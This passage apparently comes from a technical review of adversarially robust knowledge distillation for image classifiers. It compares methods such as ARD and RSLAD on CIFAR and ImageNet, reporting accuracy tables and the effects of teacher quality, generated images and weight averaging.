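Goldblum and colleagues' original ARD results are for MobileNetV2, a much smaller student than ResNet-18. It has 5% of the parameters of its WRN-34-10 teacher and uses 1.4% of the multiply-add operations. With 32-bit weights, it takes up about 9 MB, compared with 185 MB for the teacher. The table shows their main results, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-20. Hard labels had 7% of the loss weight for the CIFAR-100 student and none for the CIFAR-10 student.

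| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Teacher, WRN-34-10 with TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, plain adversarial training | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, ARD | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher, WRN-34-10 with plain adversarial training | 59.90% | 28.36% |
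| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, plain adversarial training | 55.62% | 22.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, ARD | 55.47% | 27.64% |

Retention is 89% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100. ARD leads plain adversarial training by 3.5 and 4.8 points.

The ARD student kept its lead under stronger PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, it scored 49.98% after 1,000 PGD steps, compared with 46.51% for the adversarially trained student. With 100 random restarts of 20 steps, they scored 50.30% and 46.79%. AutoAttack did not exist when Goldblum and colleagues ran these tests. When Zi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with it, ARD led plain adversarial training by 2.0 points and TRADES by 1.2. ARD therefore does make a network small enough for a phone more robust than these methods do, but by less than the original table suggests.

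When Zi and colleagues train both networks with RSLAD, a ResNet-18 is only 1.3 points more robust than a MobileNetV2 but needs about six times as many multiply-adds. MobileNetV2 therefore looks like the better choice for a device with little power to spare. The multiply-add count is only a rough guide to speed, though, because running time also depends on the hardware and software.

### Students that exceed their teachers

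Some students are more robust than their teachers, even when both have the same architecture. Goldblum and colleagues used ARD to distill an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18. The student's robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 51.21%, compared with 44.46% for the teacher, and its clean accuracy was 79.49%, compared with 76.54%. Distilling a MobileNetV2 into another MobileNetV2 raised robust accuracy only from 46.90% to 47.95%.

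Much of the ResNet-18's improvement probably comes from having a poor teacher. With plain adversarial training, Zi and colleagues got 83.38% clean accuracy and about 50% under PGD-20 from the same architecture, so Goldblum and colleagues' teacher was well below what a ResNet-18 can do. Their distilled student was still less robust than Zi and colleagues' TRADES network, which scored 52.66% or 53.68% depending on the version of PGD-20. Distillation seems to have compensated for the teacher's poor training. The MobileNetV2 teacher had a smaller shortfall, which would explain its small gain.

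A student can still improve on a well-trained teacher, but by less. An RSLAD student beat its TRADES-trained ResNet-18 teacher by 1.5 points, a gain Zi and colleagues attribute to "robust underfitting" in the first round of training.

Part of the improvement may come from the student's stricter goal of keeping the teacher's clean prediction under attack. Protection against late overfitting seems to matter more. When both networks train for 300 epochs, the self-distilled ResNet-18 leads the TRADES network by 1.25 points at their best checkpoints and by 3.1 at their last.

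When the teacher and student have the same architecture, the teacher should come from its most robust epoch, because an overfitted teacher makes the student overfit more.

### Generated images

Students are less robust than a teacher of the same size when the teacher was trained on far more images. Two of the teachers that Lee and Chung took from RobustBench are about as small as the student. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 partly on generated images, and Gowal and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with 100 million images from a diffusion model. The table compares these two with Zi and colleagues' TRADES network, which was trained on only the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. It lists the CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack of each teacher and its best ResNet-18 student.

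| Teacher | Training images | Teacher's accuracy | Best student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 only | 49.23% | 50.75% |
| Sehwag ResNet-18 | With generated images | 55.54% | 49.69% |
| Gowal PreActResNet-18 | With generated images | 58.50% | 50.46% |

The teachers differ by more than nine points, but the students are all within about one point of each other. All three students trained on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the simplest explanation is that soft labels for those images cannot convey most of what a teacher learned from millions of others. Differences in the teachers' confidence may also contribute, and the students' training schedules and distillation methods differed too.

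The same two networks also show that limited capacity does not explain why distilled students reach only 53%. The Sehwag network has the same architecture as the student and is two points more robust than the best distilled student. The Gowal network is five points more robust and has 87.35% clean accuracy, with only 12% more parameters than a ResNet-18. For someone who can generate or download that many images, training on them is a better first step than distillation.

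Combining the two would be easy in principle, because RSLAD needs no hard labels and a robust teacher could label generated images as readily as real ones. Neither Zi and colleagues nor Lee and Chung tried this, and the added benefit is hard to predict. Extra images should reduce overfitting, but much of distillation's benefit also comes from reducing overfitting, so the gains might overlap. But the student would also learn from the teacher's labels how the teacher behaves on many more inputs, which is why data augmentation helped when students learned from clean images alone.

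### Weight averaging and weight perturbation

Weight averaging adds almost no computation. With the Gowal WRN-28-10 as teacher, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of all six existing methods that Lee and Chung tested by 2.9 to 6.0 points. But this teacher was unsuitable, and even with averaging, five of the six methods only matched TRADES, which used neither a teacher nor averaging.

In the *LTD* experiments, adversarial weight perturbation raised the robustness of Chen and Lee's WRN-34-10 by 1.8 points, about as much as RSLAD gained on ResNet-18. Zi and colleagues found that using it on the teacher made almost no difference to their student. Perturbing the student's weights during distillation seems more promising, because the student is the network that overfits, but they did not test this.

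Distillation still adds some robustness to a small network trained only on the original images. The fairest estimate for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is two points, which is RSLAD's lead over TRADES when both train for 300 epochs and keep their best checkpoint. A better teacher may double that. The student distilled from the Chen WRN-34-10 reaches 53.45%, 4.2 points above Zi and colleagues' TRADES network, although different researchers trained the two. A direct test would train TRADES with the same weight averaging, weight perturbation and number of epochs as the distilled student.

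### Larger images and smaller networks

How much robustness a student keeps on ImageNet depends heavily on the perturbation limit. Shao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to match its teacher's input gradients. It had 75% of the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy at a limit of 0.003, but only 13% at 0.01. That student learned from clean images, so these figures probably understate how much robustness adversarial distillation could preserve. The ImageNet students in *MMT-ARD* trained on attacked images, but the baseline students also had a robust teacher, so the results do not show the gain from distillation. Lee and Chung leave open whether their findings about teachers hold on ImageNet.

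The clearest evidence on students smaller than MobileNetV2 comes from *MixACM*, where WRN-10-1 became fairly robust with adversarial training but gained hardly any robustness from distillation on clean images. Distilling a good teacher into WRN-10-1 on attacked images would be a useful experiment.

Results from slightly larger networks are somewhat encouraging. In Lee and Chung's 2026 experiments, the MobileNetV2s trained with TRADES all withstood PGD on 24,112 of the CIFAR-10 training images. Those distilled from the Chen teacher all withstood it on 30,164, or 25% more. The increase was 26% for ResNet-18 and 12% for WRN-34-10, so a good teacher helped the two small architectures about equally, and more than it helped the large one. However, these counts cover only training images. The benefit also may not continue at much smaller sizes, because the number of images that no network learns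 robustly rises quickly as networks shrink.
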